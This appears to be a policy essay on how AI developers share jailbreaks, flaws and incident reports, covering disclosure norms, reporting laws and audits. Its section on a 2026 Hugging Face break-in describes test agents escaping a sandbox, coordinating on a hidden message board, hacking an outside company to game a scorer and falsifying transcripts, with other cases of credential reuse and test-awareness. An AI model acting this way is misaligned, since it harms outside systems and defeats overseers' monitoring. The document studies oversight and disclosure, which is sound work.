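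Most security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol to mark the information they share. A British government centre devised this set of labels in the early 2000s. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the current version, which has five labels.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
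| TLP:AMBER | Those people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Alder would probably choose AMBER+STRICT, which lets Birch's safety engineers read the report but keeps it from Birch's customers. The more restrictive RED label would work worse, because the one engineer who received the report could not ask colleagues to install the monitor.

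The labels are a convention and create no legal duty by themselves. A recipient who ignores them mainly risks being excluded from future sharing. They also restrict only who may read the information, so Birch could comply with AMBER+STRICT and still use Alder's collection of attacks to improve a competing product. Alder would need a contract to prevent that.

### Sending it directly or through a hub

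Direct messages are fast, but every company needs a trusted contact at every other. Six companies need 15 such links, and twenty need 190. With a hub, each company needs only one link. A hub can also remove the sender's name, although with so few developers in the industry, the details of a flaw may still identify the sender.

In cybersecurity the hubs are information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), industry bodies encouraged by a 1998 presidential directive. Members send reports and technical indicators, such as the address of a server that attackers control. The centre's staff compare these with other reports, add context, and circulate the result through a members' portal or a feed that security software can read. A hub fails when members stop trusting it, as Next Generation Software Services did with CERT.

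The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for such a centre for AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In February 2026 a senior official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, described the project as an ongoing policy dialogue and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

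Some existing information-sharing bodies doubt that AI needs a new one. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the established centres. The Frontier Model Forum's director similarly told Congress that building on trusted relationships is faster than starting from scratch (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Both represent channels that a new centre might displace. They are probably right about speed, but hospitals and water companies that use AI also need warnings, and the Forum's channel doesn't reach them.

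### How much members contribute

Most participants in these schemes receive far more than they give. Automated Indicator Sharing, a free US government service, passes threat data between computers. According to press reports in mid-2018, only six organisations outside the federal government were sending data, while about 200 received it. The count may understate participation, because one contributor can be a sharing centre representing many companies. The service also depended heavily on a few sources. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large contributor had stopped sharing data.

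Bouwman and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members that collected web addresses used in COVID-19 scams. Its list came mostly from existing industry sources. Members also submitted addresses of their own, but many never reached the list because the group's automatic check relied on whether other security scanners had already flagged them. Among the listed addresses that related to COVID-19, existing systems had already identified only about 25%, compared with 58% for the list as a whole. The group was most useful when its members knew of addresses that the industry didn't, but the check that kept out false alarms also tended to exclude those submissions.

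These records fit Gordon and colleagues' pessimistic model of free-riding better than Gal-Or and Ghose's optimistic one. Six AI developers may still do better than 200 loosely connected organisations, because members of a small group notice when one of them never contributes. The volume of data is also a poor measure of its value. Meserole asked Congress to favour signal over volume, and one tested account of Alder's flaw would be more useful to Birch than a thousand prompts that every company already blocks.

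### Action and feedback

Alder's report may reach Birch's policy staff but not its engineers. If it does reach the engineers, they may block Alder's exact example and miss the general method. They may also decide that the monitor costs too much, and Alder can't compel them to install it.

Feedback is easy to neglect because it doesn't improve Birch's own product. But if Birch found that the monitor wrongly flagged thousands of biology students, Alder would want to know, as would anyone about to install it. Silence also makes Alder less likely to share again, because it can't tell whether its warning was useful or ignored. Birch does have a reason to stay silent, because a reply would be written proof that its own product had the flaw.

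### Coordinated disclosure

A different method, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, was developed for outsiders who find flaws in other people's software. The finder tells the vendor privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. If several vendors have the same flaw, a coordinator notifies them all and arranges a common publication date. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University (CERT/CC) has done this since 1988, and by default publishes 45 days after its first report to the vendor. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, generally allows 90 days. The deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, but publication can expose users if the repair isn't ready. When many vendors are involved, one early repair may also reveal the flaw to attackers before the other vendors have fixed it.

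OpenAI sets no fixed deadline when it reports flaws in other companies' software. It usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, but reserves the right to go ahead without it if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the vendor doesn't respond or fails to act with proper care.

People who find dangerous flaws in OpenAI's own models have no such right. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic's NDA covers even flaws it has already fixed. Some secrecy is reasonable because a variation on a fixed jailbreak may still work, and its output can itself be dangerous. These risks justify withholding the prompts and answers, but they are a weak reason to keep secret for ever that somebody broke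 the safeguard.

Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model has looser terms and requires no NDA. People who find jailbreaks may publish them once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over its cyber capabilities.

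### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel between AI developers is a voluntary agreement that all the members of the Frontier Model Forum had signed by March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the Chinese developers are not members. The agreement covers three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from
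- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work
- capabilities of concern, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum also restricts how recipients may use the information, which the Traffic Light Protocol does not. It permits nine uses: threat detection, safety-specific model development, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring, and searching for weaknesses in a company's own systems. In principle, this rule lowers the commercial cost of sharing, but it would be hard to enforce. For instance, model development may include generating training data to close a known safety gap, and Alder has no obvious way to check that Birch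 used Alder's data only for that purpose.

Before the agreement, the Forum tried a simpler approach. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum briefed members on the main lessons and alerted relevant researchers at other companies, who might otherwise have missed the publications.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members have shared the kinds of information their agreement covers, and mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. In May it said that sharing had led to concrete safety improvements across member firms. It plans a trial with other frontier AI companies.

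Outsiders can't test these claims because the agreement is unpublished, and the Forum hasn't said how many items members have shared or given an example of a flaw that one member found and another repaired. Outsiders also don't know whether all six companies contribute or one supplies nearly everything, whether a member may withhold a serious finding, what happens to a company that misuses a rival's information, or whether a member may pass a shared finding to an auditor. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), which examines companies' reporting practices, also describes the details of how the agreement is implemented and used as unclear.

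Some of this secrecy protects the public, because a collection of working jailbreaks is dangerous. But the Forum could publish the number of reports from each member and the median time to a fix without helping attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on how much the companies use the channel. Until the Forum publishes such figures, its statements are evidence of little more than the channel's existence and the fact that members have used it.

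### The exchange on copied models

The best-documented use of the channel is against rivals who copy models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies often distill their own models, but the practice becomes adversarial when an outsider does it at scale and against the terms of service of the teacher's developer. A copier whom OpenAI has blocked can move to Anthropic, so each company can benefit from knowing what the others have seen.

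The companies had money at stake. The Hindustan Times version of the report included an estimate by US officials that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

Meserole argued in testimony two months later that copying a model creates a safety risk, because the student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the model openly, anyone can use those abilities without restriction. He noted that attackers have used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company accused of such copying, in cyberattacks. This example only weakly supports his argument, because it doesn't show that the attackers relied on anything DeepSeek had copied.

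The exchange probably protected both the public and the companies' commercial interests, but how much it helped each depends on what the copiers wanted. Blocking the transfer of advanced hacking skills protects the public, whereas if the copiers wanted a cheap chatbot to write emails, almost all the benefit goes to the companies. The companies would have had a commercial reason to cooperate even if every copy had kept its safeguards.

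For the same reason, the episode is weak evidence about whether the companies would share a safeguard. In the decision rule, c was very low because the companies were helping one another against a common competitor, whereas sharing Alder's monitor would help Birch compete against Alder.

It is also unclear whether the agreement covers copying. A copier may hold an ordinary paid account and merely break the terms of service, and whether that counts as "unauthorised access" depends on the agreement's text. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said it would be especially valuable for adversarial distillation.

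### A disclosure in gene synthesis

Biologists have a public example of the whole sequence, from a private warning to controlled publication. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous sequences. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools for designing proteins had exposed weaknesses in this software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) described the response in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*.

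The researchers kept the finding confidential and treated it like a newly discovered software flaw. They brought in DNA manufacturers, the developers of several screening tools and biosecurity specialists. The developers tested their own software, wrote patches and distributed them to the manufacturers that used it. The researchers published the finding only after that, about two years after the discovery. The updated tools still missed roughly 3% of the test sequences that the researchers judged most likely to be dangerous.

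The article describes the problem in general terms and leaves out the most sensitive data and code. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds that material and sorts it into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must identify themselves and explain their purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that stops being dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

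Commercial conditions made this easier than it would be for Alder. Microsoft doesn't sell DNA, so it lost nothing by helping the companies that do, and there were so few screening tools that the researchers could approach each developer individually. The people who ran the process also wrote the account of it, and the repairs made no difference at manufacturers that don't screen their orders. Still, *Science* accepted a paper whose full data readers can get only by applying, which counters a common objection to sharing, that scientists must choose between publishing a hazard and hiding it.

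### Flaws that affect several developers' models

A jailbreak that works on one developer's model may also work on another's, because developers train on similar data and use similar safeguards. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls such flaws transferable and argues that reporting them to one company at a time isn't sufficient. Under its proposals, researchers would file reports in a standard format and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would open broad disclosure programmes and promise not to sue people who test in good faith. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to all affected developers and other parties.

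Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company's reward programme under an NDA may not be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would take in reports, grade them by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once. It would set a limited embargo to give developers time for repairs. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a reward funded by the developers, and release statistics on how quickly each company fixed its models.

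Researchers from six American universities introduced FLARE-AI in July 2026, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. It still depends on developers choosing to respond.

A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves. The clearinghouse could reduce this risk by deleting prompts once developers have confirmed the flaw. Embargoes work poorly for open-weight models, which people download and run themselves. The developer can repair the next version but can't recall the copies already in use, so publishing a flaw may expose them permanently.

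### Early warning of dangerous capabilities

The developer of an affected model can usually do something about a flaw. A new capability also concerns people who don't build AI. If Alder finds that its unreleased model can break into water companies' control systems, those companies need time to prepare.

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, propose an early-warning system. Developers and others who find evidence of a dangerous capability would send it to a central coordinator, either voluntarily or because the law required it. The coordinator would pass the important reports to the government agencies and companies best placed to respond. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) also recommends telling other developers about such findings, so that they could revise the safety thresholds in their own policies. It suggests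 that the information could help with emergency planning too.

Existing arrangements haven't kept governments well informed. Meserole told Congress that the cyber skills of the spring 2026 models fit a long trend and should not have been a surprise, yet policymakers had known fairly little about that trend. By then, the Forum's agreement had covered capabilities of concern for more than a year, but only among its members. Many developers also have voluntary channels to the US government. Either these channels carried too little information, or the warnings didn't reach decision-makers.

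In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, news that a rival is close can lead a company to cut corners, which is a reason to treat rivals and defenders differently here. The water companies need to know what kind of attack to expect and roughly when. Birch may need to know which tests revealed the capability, so it can run them on its own model. Neither needs to know how Alder trained the model. But even careful editing can't hide from Birch that the capability is achievable.

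### How widely to circulate a warning

A warning is worth sending to one more recipient if

b > q·H

where b is the harm that this recipient can prevent, q is the chance that it leaks the warning, and H is the harm a leak would do. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others. With six recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%. With 200 it is about 87%. A warning sent to every member of a large sharing centre should therefore contain nothing that would be disastrous in the wrong hands.

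Under Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, circulating a warning can raise the severity of the flaw it describes. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets the full score once it is public.

Secrecy is also risky, because attackers may find the flaw independently while most defenders know nothing about it. If criminals are already trading a jailbreak, a leak adds little harm and Alder should warn every developer it can reach. If nobody else seems to know of it, and only three companies can repair it, Alder should tell those three. In cases between these, it can split the report. It could send hundreds of organisations a short notice that a class of attack exists, with advice on what to monitor, and give the working prompts only to the engineers who need them for testing.

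The right audience for a report also grows with time. The risk of sharing it falls once the main developers have repaired their models, so a report that was too dangerous for 200 readers in March may be safe for all of them in September. Someone has to decide to share it more widely, and a company embarrassed by the flaw has little reason to. The CERT Coordination Center sets a 45-day deadline for disclosure, so the vendor does not make that decision. The Frontier Model Forum has not disclosed whether its agreement contains any rule for releasing what members have shared.

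## Reporting and investigating accidents and near misses

A company that finds a flaw in its own product can usually decide whether to warn anyone. The case for requiring it to report is stronger after an accident or a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. American aviation has collected near-miss reports for fifty years, while frontier AI developers have had reporting duties only since 2025.

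Every reporting system has to define which events count, how soon a report is due, who receives it, who else may read it, and whether the authorities may punish the person who filed it. Then somebody has to investigate and pass on the lessons. A mistake in one part can make the others less effective. For example, if reports go to the agency that imposes fines, people will tend to report only what they expect the agency to find out anyway.

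### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

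The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA pays for the system but asked NASA to run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, this was because the FAA expected its own enforcement role to discourage people from using the system.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others in aviation may send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and may call the reporter with questions. A strip at the top of the form has the reporter's name, address and the date. NASA returns this strip to the reporter, deletes its own record of it, and removes other identifying details from the account. It destroys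 the original report once the final version is in its public database.

When a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, though NASA can't order a repair. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather.

Reporters get some protection in return. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

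- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having filed a report. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes.

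Accidents are excluded because a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates them whether or not the airline wants it to. Confidentiality and leniency therefore apply mainly to near misses and hazards.

### What the number of reports can show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

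These figures are a poor measure of danger. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, but this does not mean that each flight became 39% safer. By 2023 they had risen by 62%. NASA called that year's surge a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. It may well have been, but heavier traffic or more mistakes would also have produced more reports.

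NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify the reports either. ACSF (2026), a business aviation safety group, sensibly concludes that data from a similar voluntary programme can direct attention to where risk is concentrated, but can't yet show how much the risk has changed.

An AI company that reports twenty incidents may likewise be more honest than one that reports none, or may have better monitoring. Confidentiality is also harder to provide in AI, because a report about a frontier model could come from only a handful of companies, while an ASRS report could come from any of many thousands of pilots. A closer parallel to ASRS would be a channel that let individual engineers report near misses without first persuading their employer to do so.

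### Reporting duties for frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring its wording close to California's, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports.

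| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
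| How soon | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an imminent danger, a suitable law enforcement or public safety agency | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
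| Near misses | Only through the deception category | Only through the deception category | No duty to report, though a near miss may oblige a company to review its safety framework |
| Internal deployment | Covered | Covered on similar wording | Doubtful if the developer never puts the model on the market |

Under the EU Code, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. They then send updates and a final report. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, will report to national authorities under a separate article of the AI Act once it applies.

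California's SB 53 sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The deception category is the only one that requires no actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

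California has largely left the reporting of near misses to voluntary channels, as the Frontier Model Forum prefers. A rule like California's would not have required a report of the United crew's near miss in 1974, although such a report could have prevented the TWA crash.

SB 53 includes some of the other parts of a reporting system. It exempts reports from public records requests and requires the state to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. It protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the law has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver of penalties, so a company that reports its own violation is not entitled to leniency.

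### How the attack on Hugging Face became public

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some of the agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline below draws mainly on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

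| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocks out an internal software service. OpenAI closes the known route, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says that it has told law enforcement. It doesn't know whose model was responsible |
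| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face and notifies the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were involved |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a technical report and OpenAI adds further details |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish separate reports |

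OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

OpenAI then went public within a day, but it had been much slower to notice the problem. It learned that the agents had gained control of a Hugging Face server nine days after it happened, and about eight weeks after the first signs in May. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.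 A reporting deadline that runs from discovery does not address this kind of delay, and it gives a company with poor monitoring more time to report.

The early statements also needed correcting. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called one of the models "pre-release", and a week later explained that it was an internal research prototype never meant for release. OpenAI also said at first that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but the outside investigators later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if it is based on the assumption that the company already knows the cause. The EU Code's staged reports are a reasonable answer, because they let a company give the basic facts early and explain the cause when it knows more.

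### The outside investigation

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

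The investigators examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later added a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check whether anything was missing, the investigators looked for the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. They estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

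The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had communicated through the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been told to exploit a software flaw that could not be exploited, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer instead. They attacked Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

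At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of which were small tests. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they meant to deceive the scorer rather than any human.

That last finding matters under SB 53. Without deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale, only the deception category could apply. The test was designed to measure hacking rather than deceit, which points towards a duty to report. But it is debatable whether fooling an automated scorer counts as deceiving the developer, or shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU Code fits the event better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches. However, about 95% of the agents ran on a model that was never on the market. Most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released to the market.

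#### Using AI to investigate AI

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many were millions of words or word fragments long, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious.

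The investigators found several such errors and expect that others remain. They could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that Greenblatt later wrote that the output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. These problems weaken the account of individual agents' motives more than they weaken the central facts, because the investigators could partly check the scale of the activity against the raw messages.

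#### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, which left out the message boards of May and the agents' continued attack on OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. They also agreed not to assess the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the early warnings.

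OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims.

### Other incidents in the summer of 2026

By 28 July, OpenAI had found in its review of the Hugging Face attack that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts during other tests. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed two further incidents, both at organisations that were testing its models.

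One incident took place at Irregular, a security testing company that had told the models they had no internet access, when a configuration mistake had in fact given it to them. The made-up name of a practice target happened to match a real website, and a model broke into the site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same test environment.

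The other incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute, whose monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute stopped the activity within about an hour, then identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that the other developer's agent had left exposed. The institute could reconstruct this because it was running both models, which neither company could have done from its own records.

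These discoveries came within nine days of OpenAI's statement about Hugging Face, but there is little evidence that the statement prompted them. The institute found its incident through ordinary monitoring, and OpenAI doesn't say what led Irregular to look. Similar events had come to light earlier. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, which adds that Anthropic had also reported escapes from test environments. The July disclosures gave other developers specific signs to look for, such as unexpected internet access and agents leaving messages for one another.

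OpenAI took longer to disclose an incident in Australia. In June 2026 its technology gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until September, whereas it had notified Hugging Face the same day it made the connection.

One important difference was that Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and gone to the police, so OpenAI could not have kept its part quiet for long without serious risk. Two cases are too few to show that publicity was the deciding factor, but they do expose a gap in the rules. None of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code generally requires a developer to notify an organisation when the developer's model breaks into its systems. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require this, depending on where the victim is and what the model accessed.

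### Independent investigation and candour

After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR wants these researchers to find out what drove the behaviour and how training produced it. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts first.

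The August investigation was of the narrower kind. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts and interviews, but not the main model or the training data. OpenAI has since said that cheating and unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. This explanation is plausible, and more credible because it is somewhat embarrassing to the company, but Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to test it.

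The main argument against going further is that companies will stop inviting investigators if the results hurt them. Wijk and colleagues took this seriously. They write that they knew their report might discourage other developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. It was honest of them to say so, but it also shows the weakness of investigation by invitation, because the investigator needs the company's goodwill to be let in next time. Mother Jones makes a similar complaint about the terms on which OpenAI later agreed to admit four outside assessors. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

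Fear of exposure is a stronger reason to keep reports confidential when they concern near misses than when they concern attacks on outsiders. A company can easily keep quiet about an agent that does something it wasn't meant to do but causes no damage, so regulators will hear of such events only if reporting them is fairly safe. A break-in that the victim has already detected is harder to hide, so a compulsory investigation would reduce candour less in such cases.

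American aviation handles near misses and accidents separately. Pilots can report near misses confidentially, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand evidence after an accident. Federal law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which removes one reason to resist an investigation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted AI companies to accept NTSB-level access, and suggested requiring it by law for incidents above a set level of severity. The law would have to define that level in advance, since a company in a crisis would have an incentive to argue that its incident falls below it.

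A confidential channel might also have helped in May, when an OpenAI team saw the message board and the news did not reach the people who needed it. But the team would have had to recognise that the board was worth reporting. ASRS avoids this problem by accepting reports of any event, however minor, that someone in aviation thinks may have compromised safety, and having trained analysts decide which reports matter.

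## What an outside audit examines and what it can establish

The outsiders who studied the attack on Hugging Face began after it was over, and OpenAI limited what they could examine. Ideally, an auditor starts earlier, with a claim the developer makes about its own safety. AI has no settled procedure for such an audit, but Brundage and colleagues have proposed principles for one. Applying them to Alder, the hypothetical company with the leaky biology filter, gives roughly seven steps.

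### The steps of an audit

The auditor and Alder first choose a claim specific enough for a test to disprove, such as "Our monitor stops at least 95% of attempts to get weapons advice by spreading a request over several conversations" rather than "Our safeguards are robust." Brundage and colleagues want audits, taken together, to cover four types of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Company policies only partly cover the last type, and the laws in California and New York leave it out.

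Next they need a standard for deciding whether 95% is good enough. It can come from Alder's own policy, the law or industry best practice. Alder's policy is the easiest to apply, but a company with a lax policy can pass by following it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to define their own measures and criteria. The two sides should settle the standard before testing starts, because afterwards both will know which standard Alder would pass.

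They then agree on access: what the auditor may examine, how to store that material, what would widen or narrow the permission, and who settles disputes. Audits often become weak at this step. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

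The fourth step is gathering evidence. Alder's auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, devises new attacks, reads logs and incident records, and asks staff how they decided the monitor was ready. If Alder refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as auditors in other fields do.

Suppose the monitor stops 97 of the auditor's 100 attacks. Before accepting the claim, the auditor has to test other explanations for that score:

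- The attackers may have lacked skill. Specialists with more time could try again.
- Alder may have tuned the monitor to the tests it expected. The auditor can use attacks that Alder has never seen.
- Customers may be using a different version. The auditor can compare the statistical pattern of answers from both.
- The model may have recognised the test and behaved unusually well. Checking this takes a look at its reasoning or its internal workings.
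- The score may be luck. A monitor that really stops only 94% of attacks would score 97 or better about one time in seven, so 100 attacks are too few to establish 95%.

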